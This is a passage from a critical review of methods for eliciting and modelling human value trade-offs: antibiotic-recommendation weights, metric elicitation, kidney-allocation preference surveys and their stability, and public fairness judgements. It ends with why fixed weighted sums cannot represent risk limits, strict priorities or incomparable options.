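The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.196), but the other three are far too large for chance to explain. The paper's abstract describes the last row as fewer intravenous antibiotics, but the row counts drugs that have an intravenous form, however the patient took them. Some drugs come in both forms, so the same choice can count in both of the last two rows. The system's figures in those rows add up to 100.2 percent, but only 83.6 percent of its choices acted on the bacteria, so about 17 percent of patients would have received an effective drug that comes in both forms. The gap between 31.2 and 65.8 percent therefore does not show how many patients would have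 avoided a drip.

Even with that correction, the system's choices were much narrower than the doctors' and worked about as often against the bacteria in the urine. If all these patients needed treatment only for a urinary infection, many of the broad prescriptions were unnecessary. The system's choices at different levels of severity support this reading. It also chose mainly intravenous drugs for the most seriously ill patients, and most of its additional oral and Access choices were for patients of intermediate severity.

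But the doctors may have been treating something else. The system assumes that someone has already decided to treat a urinary infection, but 48 percent of the patients had no such diagnosis in their records. A third had no recorded symptoms that suggested a urinary infection, and another third had only general signs such as fever, confusion or low blood pressure. A doctor who suspects pneumonia or a bloodstream infection needs a drug that works outside the bladder, whichever bacteria later grow in the urine. Nitrofurantoin, which had the highest typical utility in the study, is unsuitable when the infection may have reached the kidneys. Howard and colleagues suggest that the system could exclude it in such cases, but their main comparison did not. The comparison also didn't account for allergies, although 12.5 percent of the patients had a recorded allergy to beta-lactams, the group that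 includes penicillin.

To test some of these concerns, the researchers repeated the comparison on 112 patients who had a recorded urinary infection and allergy information, and stopped the system from choosing drugs a patient was allergic to. The main differences remained, and in the most severely ill patients every drug the system chose acted on the bacteria. Allergies and wrong diagnoses are therefore less likely to explain the whole gap. But a diagnosis recorded for the visit doesn't show what the doctor suspected when choosing the drug, and the data still didn't include whether a patient could keep tablets down.

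Some of the gap may also reflect different priorities. The weights came from British prescribers in 2024, whereas the prescriptions came from one American hospital between 2008 and 2019. The system also gives points for Access drugs, so its lead in the second row is partly a result of its design. The comparison is good evidence that narrower drugs would often have acted on the bacteria, but weak evidence that the doctors chose badly. A stronger study would record what each doctor suspected at the time and their reasons for disagreeing with the recommendation.

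The simulation counted Access drugs, which are a proxy for resistance, and did not measure resistance itself. The University of Liverpool's press announcement, *Algorithm supports doctors, helping tackle antimicrobial resistance*, goes further than the data when it describes the recommendations as less likely to lead to resistance.

### Narrowing a weight by comparing errors

Metric elicitation is a way of asking people how they trade one kind of wrong decision against another, which the Liverpool survey left out. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, propose showing a doctor the results of two classifiers and asking which she prefers, so that she never has to state a weight for each kind of error. Each result is an error profile, such as 31 missed infections and 281 unnecessary treatments.

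The method relies on a link between weights and cut-offs. If a missed infection is v times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the best policy is to treat everyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + v). Each weight has its own best cut-off, so finding the doctor's favourite cut-off also gives her weight, as *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) explains. The further the cut-off is from her favourite in either direction, the less she likes the results, so a computer can find it with binary search, which repeatedly discards half of the remaining range.

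Suppose 1,000 patients have risks of infection spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A cut-off of t leaves 500t² infections untreated and leads to 500(1 − t)² unnecessary treatments. The doctor considers a missed infection twice as bad as an unnecessary treatment, though she has never put a number on it. The table shows four questions and her answers. Each profile lists missed infections first, then unnecessary treatments.

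| Cut-offs compared | Profile at lower cut-off | Profile at higher cut-off | She prefers | Her weight v must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 75% | 31 and 281 | 281 and 31 | Lower | Above 1 |
| 12.5% and 37.5% | 8 and 383 | 70 and 195 | Higher | Between 1 and 3 |
| 31.3% and 43.8% | 49 and 236 | 96 and 158 | Lower | Between 1.7 and 3 |
| 28.1% and 34.4% | 40 and 258 | 59 and 215 | Higher | Between 1.7 and 2.2 |

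In the first question, she prefers a cut-off of 25 percent to one of 75 percent, so her favourite cut-off is below 50 percent and v is above 1. After four answers, her favourite must be between 31.25 and 37.5 percent, a range that contains her true cut-off of one-third.

One question per round is enough here only because the risks are evenly spread, so she always prefers the cut-off closer to her favourite. In general, Hiranandani and colleagues' algorithm asks four questions per round. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) describes a version for human subjects that needs at most three per round and stops when the search interval is 0.05 or narrower. The number of questions still grows slowly as the required precision increases, because ten halvings make the interval about a thousand times smaller. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method based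 on such comparisons can do fundamentally better.

The method shows people only error profiles that some classifier can achieve, because nobody could build a system from a doctor's answer that she prefers no errors at all. The method also extends to ratio measures such as the F₁ score, which combines the share of infections the system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

People make mistakes, and binary search never returns to a half it has discarded. A wrong answer to the first question in the example would put v below 1, even if the doctor answered the rest correctly. Hiranandani and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people answer wrongly only when the two profiles are almost equally good, as in the fourth question. The profiles in that question have total harms of about 337 and 333 under the doctor's weights, so choosing the wrong one would change the final policy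 only slightly. But a tired doctor can also misread an easy question, so a practical system should repeat some questions to check.

In the 2018 experiments, a computer answered the questions using a hidden metric. When the answers were noise-free and the data artificial, the method recovered the simple weighted metrics almost perfectly. It did much worse with some of the ratio measures on real data, where the achievable profiles form a jagged edge. These tests show that the search works if a person has a stable weight, but they don't show whether people have one.

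### Pooling answers to allocate kidneys

The methods so far can describe one person's trade-offs, but a transplant programme needs a single rule for everyone. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, pooled many people's answers to set priorities for kidney exchanges, which are for patients who have a willing donor with an incompatible kidney. Two patients can swap donors if each donor's kidney suits the other patient, and larger groups can swap in a circle.

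Exchange algorithms usually look for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, and several sets often tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others each have type B and a donor of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, so one of those two won't get a transplant. An ordinary algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily.

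Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about patients a kidney allocation policy should and should not consider. The most popular facts to consider were age, health-related behaviour and general health. The researchers turned these into three attributes with two values each: aged 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These give eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Another 289 people then chose which patient in each pair should receive a kidney.

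A Bradley–Terry model turned the 8,092 answers into a score for each kind of patient. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission came second with 0.236. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission came last with 0.003. In a version that scores each attribute separately, being 70 divides a patient's score by about 11, heavy drinking by about 8 and skin cancer by about 3. The paper's table seems to list some of these scores beside the wrong patients, because they match the products of the attribute scores only in a different order. Like relative importance, these figures depend on the levels chosen for each attribute. Age would probably have had much less influence if the survey had compared patients aged 30 and 40.

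A score of 1 against 0.236 means that a random respondent would choose the first patient over the second about 81 percent of the time. This doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important, because almost everyone could share a preference that is only slight. The survey also had no questions about whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that achieve that number.

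In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 percent of every kind of patient. The new one matched about the same share overall, but it matched the top-ranked patients nearly twice as often as the bottom-ranked. Almost all of the change affected patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor of type AB. Other patients had enough possible matches that how the algorithm broke ties made little difference.

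The exact scores also made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the results hardly changed. The two sets of scores can lead to different choices. The original scores favour saving the first- and last-ranked patients over the second- and third-ranked (1.003 against 0.340), while the new ones favour the second- and third-ranked (1.997 against 1.993). But such cases seem to have been too rare to matter. So if a programme uses the scores only to break ties between plans with the same number of transplants, and never to override that number, it needs people to agree only on an order, which is much easier to establish than exact weights.

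Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores in a real exchange. The respondents were online workers who had no expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Real priorities would also need input from patients, donors and surgeons.

### Votes, averages and groups

*WeBuildAI* keeps people's answers separate for longer. It is a framework that lets the people an algorithm affects help design it. Its test case was a service that delivers donated food to organisations, and which has to balance equity between recipients against efficiency. Each participant built a model of their own views, and the models then voted on the participants' behalf.

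Someone has to choose how to combine people's views, and voting and averaging can send the food to different places. Suppose two people put a weight of 0.9 on a recipient's need and 0.1 on how close it is, and a third person does the reverse. One food bank scores 10 for need and 0 for closeness, and another scores 6 and 8. The first two people's models give the needier food bank 9 points against 6.2, so it wins the vote by two to one. If the service averages the weights instead, need gets a weight of 0.63 and the nearer food bank wins by 6.7 points to 6.3.

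The participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the process improved both procedural fairness and the distribution of donations. The first result reflects trust as much as accuracy, because a person can feel well represented by a model whose output would often differ from their own choices. The second result depends on how much equity is worth compared with efficiency, which the participants were voting on.

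Pooling weights can hide differences between specialties, as the Liverpool study shows. When Howard and colleagues fitted separate weights for each specialty, intensive care doctors favoured drugs with an intravenous form, while general practitioners and infection specialists favoured oral ones. Nitrofurantoin had the highest typical utility under most specialties' weights, but gentamicin, an injected drug, came first under those of the surgeons and intensive care doctors. The main analysis pooled all 49 prescribers, of whom 15 were infection specialists and only five were general practitioners, although most antibiotic prescribing happens in primary care. A different mix of specialties would have produced different pooled weights.

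Learning separate weights for every prescriber would avoid this but would need many answers from each. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise that sorts people into groups with similar priorities. People compare pairs of action sequences, first on each value separately and then overall. The algorithm learns one shared measure of each value, a set of weights for each group, and a policy to match each set. It favours groups whose weights predict their members' choices well and differ clearly from those of other groups.

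The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and disagree mainly about its importance. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as an example of a field with such agreement. Doctors may well agree on what counts as a cured infection, but they are less likely to agree on what counts as suffering or a fair share of organs. If two people mean different things by fairness, the weights they give it can't be compared. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method only on two artificial problems.

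## How closely learned objectives match people's judgements

A model fitted to people's answers can match their judgements in one respect but not another. The table sets out four tests of a model trained on one person's choices about who should get a kidney.

| Test | What passing shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: the model forecasts the person's choices in new cases | The model works for cases like those in the survey | It may rely on the wrong facts and fail in unusual cases |
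| Repetition: the person gives the same answers days or weeks later | The person has a steady judgement for a model to learn | The person may be steadily mistaken |
| Reasoning: the model uses the facts in the way the person does | The model should keep agreeing with the person in unfamiliar cases | The person might reject that reasoning after more thought |
| Satisfaction: the person sees the model's decisions and approves | The person accepts the results | The person may not notice who loses out |

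Prediction is the easiest to test, because researchers only have to hold some answers out of training. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues score their groups' weights this way, by the share of people's pairwise preferences that the weights reproduce. But a score of 85 percent could be poor or close to perfect, depending on how consistently people answer.

### Asking the same question ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured this consistency in two online studies. In each of ten sessions over two weeks, participants made 60 choices between two imaginary kidney patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and the facts about them reordered so that participants would be less likely to recognise the pairs. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

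Three of the six pairs were easy, and nearly everyone preferred the same patient in each. The other three were meant to be hard. In one of these, patient A had waited five years, supported an elderly relative and was underweight. After a transplant, A would gain 10 years of life and be able to work 20 hours a week. Patient B had waited three years, supported nobody and was obese, and would gain 20 years and be able to work 40 hours a week.

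The researchers defined stability as the share of a person's answers to a pair that favored the patient they chose more often. Someone who picked patient A eight times out of ten was 80 percent stable. Stability was at least 99 percent for the easy pairs but only 86 to 88 percent for the hard pairs in the second study, so people departed from their usual answer to a hard pair 12 to 14 percent of the time. For the most divisive pair in the first study, they did so 10 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 percent, which is wider than its tables support. Only five of the 52 people in the second study never changed an answer.

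Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. For the pair described above, people spent an average of 13.7 seconds on answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds on the rest. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. This makes exact weights harder to learn, because close calls are the most informative questions. The binary search for a doctor's weight, for example, ends with questions in which the two options are almost equally good.

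### The ceiling on accuracy

When a person's answers to the same case vary, a model that always gives one answer for that case can be right at most as often as the person gives their most common answer. If someone chooses A 86 percent of the time, the model does best by always predicting A, and it will be wrong 14 percent of the time.

A single rule for everybody has a lower ceiling because it must also predict the same answer for people who disagree. Its ceiling is the share of all answers that favour the more popular patient in each pair. The table shows both ceilings, calculated from Boerstler and colleagues' second study.

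| Pair of patients | Separate model for each person | One rule for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs, on average | 99% | 99% |
| Hard pair, gaining 25 or 20 years | 85.8% | 63.2% |
| Hard pair, gaining 10 or 20 years | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Hard pair, gaining 5 or 10 years | 87.9% | 71.9% |

For the pair gaining 10 or 20 years, any single rule gets at least 47 percent of answers wrong. A separate model for each person would lower that to about 14 percent, so most of the error comes from disagreement between people and the rest from individuals answering inconsistently. A transplant programme needs one rule, so it would gain much more from people reaching agreement than from each person answering more consistently.

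The highest accuracy a model could reach on a whole survey, its ceiling, depends on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs like these, the ceiling would be about 93 percent for separate models. In the second study, the researchers' own models of each person averaged 89 percent accuracy. The ceiling for that survey is unknown because most of its pairs were random and appeared only once. If it was near 93 percent, the models could have improved by only about four percentage points.

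These ceilings are slightly too high. In the second study, each pair appeared up to 20 times. A person who chose every answer by tossing a coin would still seem about 59 percent stable, because one answer usually comes up more often by luck.

Copying a person's inconsistency would not help a model predict their choices better. If a person chooses A 86 percent of the time, independently on each occasion, a model that also chooses A at random with that probability will agree with them with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76 percent. A model that always chooses A will agree with them 86 percent of the time.

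Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6 percent of the time on average, and models of different people agreed 73.4 percent of the time. The researchers were surprised that the gap was so small, but the comparison probably understates it. Each single-session model learned from about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people learned from all of a person's sessions, up to 600 answers. Even when the answers came from a perfectly consistent rule, models trained on 60 of them agreed only 88.6 percent of the time.

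### A change of mind or noise?

A fixed model is the wrong choice for someone whose views have changed. Suppose Rosa and Tom each answer the same question in ten sessions. Rosa chooses A in the first seven and B in the last three, while Tom chooses B in sessions 3, 6 and 10 and A in the rest. Both are 70 percent stable, since each chooses A in seven of the ten sessions, and a model that always predicts A is wrong three times about each of them. A model that predicts the person's previous answer is wrong only once about Rosa but five times about Tom.

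Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for such differences among 404 members of the public. Participants completed three to five sessions, each with 60 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in each session. On average, participants changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time, and more often when the facts were evenly split between the two patients.

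The researchers then grouped people by whether their answers were stable and whether the models fitted to each of their sessions were stable. About half of them fell into two groups that tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. These people may have been settling on what mattered most to them, in which case a model should follow their later answers, or getting tired, in which case the earlier answers are a better guide. Choices alone don't distinguish these explanations, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

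Instability made people harder to predict, as the ceiling implies. The researchers trained a small neural network on each person's answers. The average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both.

For the unstable group, errors also grew with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically clear for models trained on three of the four sessions tested. Steady random noise would have kept the error rate level, so the way these people answered was changing over the two weeks. Their views may have changed, but falling attention would produce a similar pattern.

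### A language model trained on pooled answers

The same study fine-tuned a language model, GPT-2, on half of the pooled answers from all participants. It made more errors than the personal models in all four groups. Its error rate was 5 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both.

This result is weak evidence about whether today's language models can reproduce people's trade-offs. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is far less capable than current systems. Pooling the answers also put it at a disadvantage, because a model that gives everybody the same prediction is limited by the lower of the two ceilings. A more informative test would show a current model some of one person's answers, ask it to predict the rest, and compare its errors with how often that person changes an answer. Even if the model predicted well, it could still be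 using the facts differently from the person.

### The same choice for different reasons

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 to study their reasoning. The researchers asked them to imagine being community members on a hospital's kidney allocation committee. Participants said which facts about patients should count, chose between the patients in each of three pairs and explained their choices.

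In one pair, which came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, patient A stood to gain 10 years and patient B 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One of these 12 reasoned that ten more years could let a dependent child grow up with a parent. Another chose A for having waited longer, thinking that the other facts cancelled out. In a prediction test, these two would count as agreeing. But if A and B swapped waiting times, only the second person would have reason to switch to B.

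People also had different reasons for using the same fact. Some treated a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and some as a place in a queue that fairness required them to respect. A model with one weight on waiting time can't represent these differences. They would matter for a patient who had just joined the list but had only a year to live. One participant said such a patient should come before someone who had waited ten years but had less need.

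Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. For example, after the interviewers said that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, some participants counted waiting time only when it reached that range. Others considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. A fixed weight for each year or each dependent does not fit such rules.

Four participants changed their views during the interview. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in some of their judgements, and some of them said more information might change their answer. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said giving each fact a weight was closest to what they did. They could say which facts mattered more, but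 not by how much.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 urged caution, mostly by asking for human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank priorities differently. Someone with this concern might reject even a model that predicted all their choices.

The interviews are better evidence that these kinds of reasoning exist than of how common they are, because the sample is too small and selective to estimate public opinion. Even in a random sample of 20 people, finding four who changed their views would be compatible with a true share of about 6 to 44 percent. All the participants lived in the United States and had signed up to an online research service. They considered only three pairs each, and the reasons people give aloud may differ from what drives their choices.

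### Considered judgement

One reply to this evidence is that a model of people's considered judgements should not copy every inconsistency in their answers. For example, which patient gets a kidney should not depend on whether the person answering the survey was tired. In their discussion of the interviews, Keswani and colleagues argue that a good model would capture how people deliberate and the rules of thumb they use, but leave out noise in how they apply their own well-considered rules. By this standard, a model that disagrees with 14 percent of a person's answers could represent that person's values better than the answers do.

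The argument is strongest for slips, such as misreading a number, and weaker when a person changes answers because two patients have almost equal claims. Suppose a person would choose the younger patient in 55 of 100 similar pairs and the older one in 45. A model that always predicts the usual answer would choose the younger patient all 100 times. It would turn a near-tie into a rule against choosing older patients, which the person may never have intended. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients even though the decision-maker may be indifferent. A lottery between patients with nearly equal claims would stay closer to what the person thinks.

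If developers alone decide which answers are noise, they can dismiss any answer that doesn't fit their model. A better method is to show people their own conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Keswani and colleagues suggest pointing out such conflicts to people who prefer to think through each case separately. If a person still can't choose, the case may be one that a model shouldn't decide.

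### Which definition of fairness people choose

None of these kidney studies asked people to judge the results of a model trained on their own answers, so they don't test whether people would be satisfied with those results. Some studies of fairness definitions partly test this by showing people an algorithm's results and asking for a judgement.

In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) showed online workers two imaginary algorithms' predictions for ten people, along with each person's actual outcome, and asked which algorithm they thought discriminated more. Each worker answered up to 20 such questions, and a computer picked each new question to narrow down which of four definitions of fairness best explained the worker's answers so far.

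The table gives an invented question of this kind. Of five women and five men, three women and one man go on to reoffend.

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Women rated high risk | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Men rated high risk | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Female reoffenders rated low risk | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Male reoffenders rated low risk | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Correct predictions | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

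A person who judges by demographic parity would call algorithm 2 more discriminatory, because it rates more women than men high risk. A person who wants equal false negative rates would instead call algorithm 1 more discriminatory, because it misses a third of female reoffenders and no male ones.

Demographic parity best explained the answers of 80 of the 100 participants who judged crime predictions and 73 of the 100 who judged skin cancer predictions. No other definition fitted more than 4 percent of participants in either case, and the rest could not be confidently matched to any of the four. The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates in crime prediction and equal accuracy in medicine.

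People may have used demographic parity because it is the easiest definition to check by eye. It requires only counting the high-risk ratings in each group, without looking at who reoffended. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving 20 people in each scenario a version that calculated all four measures for them. Demographic parity still fitted 17 of the 20 in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. They describe both results as majorities, although nine is less than half. The difficulty of the task may therefore explain some of the original cancer result.

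In the main experiment, the two algorithms in each pair were equally accurate, so participants could choose parity without giving up accuracy. In a separate survey, participants chose between three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 99 percent of men and 89 percent of women, and the most equal was right for 86 percent of both. Participants gave accuracy more weight when the predictions concerned skin cancer or jail time than when they concerned flu or bail. Many people who object to a disparity when it can be removed without losing accuracy may accept it when removing it would mean more wrong diagnoses.

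Other studies have had different results. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people asked about loans tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", which makes an applicant's chance of approval proportional to their chance of being the best choice. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), no participant put demographic parity first, and participants did not agree on a fairness measure or even a broad type of measure.

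Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI expertise to check a credit-rating system. The participants picked the characteristics that should not lead to unfair treatment, such as age or having a telephone, and matched each with a fairness measure. None chose demographic parity. They chose counterfactual fairness most often, which requires that a person's result stay the same if one characteristic changes and all the others don't. Twenty of the 26 used different measures for different characteristics, and ten changed their priorities as they worked. The gaps they would tolerate averaged 3 to 6 percent for the most common choices, compared with 20 percent in the American four-fifths rule.

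The studies offered people different options, which could explain much of the disagreement. Saxena and colleagues compared three definitions that concern individuals, which left out demographic parity, while Srivastava and colleagues tested four that compare groups, which left out counterfactual fairness. The tasks also differed. People who look at results may notice a gap between groups, while people who read explanations of each measure may think about how the system would treat one applicant. The setting may matter too, because most people accept that a loan depends on the applicant's ability to repay. These results don't support building one definition into every system on the grounds that the public prefers it.

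Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate definition of fairness is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the context. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects to using public opinion this way because it assumes that people are good judges of fairness. A majority can be comfortable with a system that treats a minority badly. Surveys can show which systems people would accept, but a case for a system's fairness also needs arguments that the people it harms could examine and dispute.

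### The missing evidence from experts

The kidney studies, the interviews and Srivastava and colleagues' experiments all tested members of the public, so they do not show whether a transplant surgeon gives the same answer twice, or whether a model of a judge's choices follows the judge's reasoning. The bail studies observed real judges, but no judge decided the same case twice. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), people with a stake in child-welfare predictions slightly preferred equalised odds to other group measures, but they disagreed about how to compare individuals. These preferences do not show whether a model could reproduce their judgements about families.

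Results from the public may not carry over to professionals. Keswani and colleagues cite a study by Krütli and others in which ethicists, health professionals and the general public preferred significantly different policies for allocating organs. They also cite work by Tong and others in which kidney specialists seemed to prioritise patients' health and preferred to leave social considerations to policymakers. But many of the lay participants in the interviews wanted to count dependents or past crimes.

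Experts may be more or less consistent than the public. A clinician who has made hundreds of allocation decisions may have settled rules, but clinicians also know more facts that might matter. In Keswani and colleagues' study of 404 people, those who used more facts changed their answers more often. Decisions about real patients may also differ from answers about imaginary ones.

The evidence on kidneys also comes largely from one group of researchers. Jana Schaich Borg, Vincent Conitzer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong co-wrote the kidney-exchange study led by Freedman, the stability study led by Boerstler, and both of the 2025 papers led by Keswani. Tests by other teams, using other ways of asking people for their judgements, would make the estimates of reversal rates more reliable.

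Testing experts for consistency need not take much of their time. If the prescribers in the Liverpool antibiotic study repeated their nine-minute ranking a few weeks later, researchers could see how much of the system's payoff function is based on judgements the prescribers still hold.

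## Aims that fixed weights cannot represent

Even an expert who answers every question consistently may have priorities that no set of weights reproduces. By a well-known theorem, anyone whose choices meet four conditions acts as if they were maximising a single number. But that number need not be a weighted sum, and some reasonable expert aims break one of the conditions.

### The case for one number

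The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out its four conditions. For a doctor choosing between treatments, they are:

- **Completeness:** for any two treatments, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
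- **Independence:** if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- **Continuity:** if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

If her choices meet all four conditions, and only then, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number such that she always prefers the treatment with the highest average utility.

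A utility function can have any shape. For example, the penalty for broad prescribing can grow with the square of the number of broad prescriptions. A weighted sum must also be linear, meaning that the exchange rate between two aims stays the same however much of each there is. Some aims violate only linearity, while others violate one of the four conditions.

| Aim | Example | What it breaks | What can represent it |
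|---|---|---|---|
| Growing harm | Resistance that rises with the square of broad prescriptions | Linearity only | A non-linear utility |
| A limit on an average or a probability | At most a 2 percent risk of serious harm | Independence and continuity | A constraint |
| A strict priority | Survival first, with cost only breaking ties | Continuity | An ordered list of utilities |
| Ignoring small differences | Drugs within 5 points of each other count as equally effective | Transitivity | Fixed bands of effectiveness |
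| Aims the expert can't weigh | Longer life against comfort | Completeness | A set of utilities |

### A limit on risk

Suppose an expert refuses any treatment with more than a 2 percent risk of serious harm and picks the cheapest of the rest. Treatment A has a risk of 1.9 percent and costs 10, B has a risk of 2.1 percent and costs 2, and C has a risk of 1.0 percent and costs 11. She chooses A.

An engineer tries to reproduce her choice by minimising cost + w × risk. The system chooses A over B only if 10 + 1.9w < 2 + 2.1w, which requires w to be above 40. It chooses A over C only if 10 + 1.9w < 11 + 1.0w, which requires w to be below 1.11. No weight meets both conditions, because A lies in a non-convex part of the Pareto front. Half the people in Keswani and colleagues' kidney interviews also used thresholds or other non-linear rules.

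One repair is to drop the weight and add a fixed penalty to the cost of any treatment over the risk limit. With a penalty of 100, the scores are 10 for A, 102 for B and 11 for C, so the system chooses A. Another repair is to minimise cost subject to a constraint that risk is at most 2 percent. If every treatment is over the limit, the penalty selects the cheapest one, however dangerous, and the constraint rules them all out. A better rule for this case, described in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), improves the first aim until it reaches the threshold and only then improves the second. With safety as the first aim, it would pick the safest treatment if none were safe enough.

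All three rules are sensitive to errors near the limit. If the model overestimated A's risk by 0.2 points, the system would switch to C. If the model underestimated B's risk by the same amount, the system would choose B. A penalty that rises steeply but smoothly around 2 percent would make the choice less abrupt.

The limit is harder to reconcile with the theorem, because risk is a probability. If the possible outcomes are "harm" and "no harm", each extra point of risk lowers average utility by the same amount, so no utility function can include a jump at 2 percent. The expert's rule violates independence. Let D be a harmless treatment that costs 10. She prefers A to B, but suppose she must choose between two coin tosses, one giving A or D and the other B or D. The overall risks are 0.95 and 1.05 percent, both within her limit, so she chooses the cheaper toss, B or D.

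If the coin then lands on B, she faces a 2.1 percent risk and wants A after all. Defenders of independence regard such reversals as a reason to follow it, since a person who violates it can make a plan she won't want to carry out. The expert could reply that she is responsible for the risk she knowingly imposes on a patient, so her limit applies after the toss. She would then refuse any gamble that might end in B. In that case, the risk at the moment of treatment is part of the outcome, and a utility function can include it.

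Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on expected totals break independence, and they show that these limits also break continuity. Suppose one drug has a risk of exactly 2 percent and costs 2, a second has a risk of 1 percent and costs 10, and a third has a risk of 3 percent and costs 1. The expert ranks them in that order. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and third drugs to be exactly as good to her as the second. But she refuses every such gamble, because any chance of getting the third drug instead of the first raises the overall risk above the 2 percent limit.

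Someone may still prefer limits for practical reasons. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that when people are uncertain or disagree, setting limits can be more robust than optimising. They compare this to how legal systems rely on prohibitions.

### Strict priorities and near ties

With a strict priority, any improvement in the first aim outweighs any change in the second. For example, a hospital that puts survival first and cost second ranks a patient's survival at no cost above survival at a cost of 100, and both above death at no cost. Continuity requires some gamble between the best and worst of these outcomes to be as good as the middle one. No such gamble exists for this hospital, because any chance of death makes the gamble worse than the middle outcome, and without that chance the gamble is better.

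A weighted sum can still reproduce a strict priority if the first aim changes in whole steps. Freedman and colleagues' kidney algorithm maximises the number of transplants and uses patients' scores only to break ties. In a pool of 50 patients with scores of at most 1, the scores can't add up to more than 50, so giving each transplant a weight of 51 produces the same choices. If some planned transplants might not go ahead, the first aim becomes the expected number of transplants. Two plans can differ in that number by any fraction, however small, so no finite weight is always large enough.

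Strict priorities can also make the second aim irrelevant. A model's estimates of two drugs' effectiveness will almost never be equal, so a doctor who considers price only in a tie would almost never consider it. Ignoring small differences in effectiveness gives price a role, but it can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose drug P works for 80 percent of patients and costs 1, Q works for 84 percent and costs 2, and R works for 88 percent and costs 3. A doctor who ignores differences under 5 percentage points prefers P to Q and Q to R because they are cheaper, but prefers R to P because it is much more effective.

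She could instead consider every drug within 5 points of the most effective one and take the cheapest, which is Q. But if the pharmacy runs out of R, Q becomes the most effective drug, and she switches to P, which is within 5 points of Q and cheaper. Fixed bands, such as 80 to 85 percent, avoid both problems, although two drugs on either side of a boundary will count as different even if they are almost equally effective.

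### Options that an expert cannot rank

Completeness fails when an expert can't rank two options but isn't indifferent between them. Suppose surgery would give a frail patient a longer life with more pain, and palliative care a shorter, more comfortable one. The doctor judges neither better.

The philosopher Ruth Chang uses the small-improvement argument to test whether such options are equally good. If surgery and palliative care were equally good, surgery that added one more week of life than the doctor first thought would be better than palliative care. If the doctor still can't say which is better, the original options were not equally good. Chang holds that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Critics reply that one option may be better without the doctor knowing which, or that "better" may be too vague to settle the question. On any of these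 views, an engineer would be wrong to record the doctor's answer as indifference.

A set of utility functions can represent preferences like these. One option counts as better than another only if every function in the set gives it a higher score. In the table, the doctor thinks length of life deserves a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and comfort gets the rest.

| Option | Length of life | Comfort | Score with a weight of 0.4 | Score with a weight of 0.6 |
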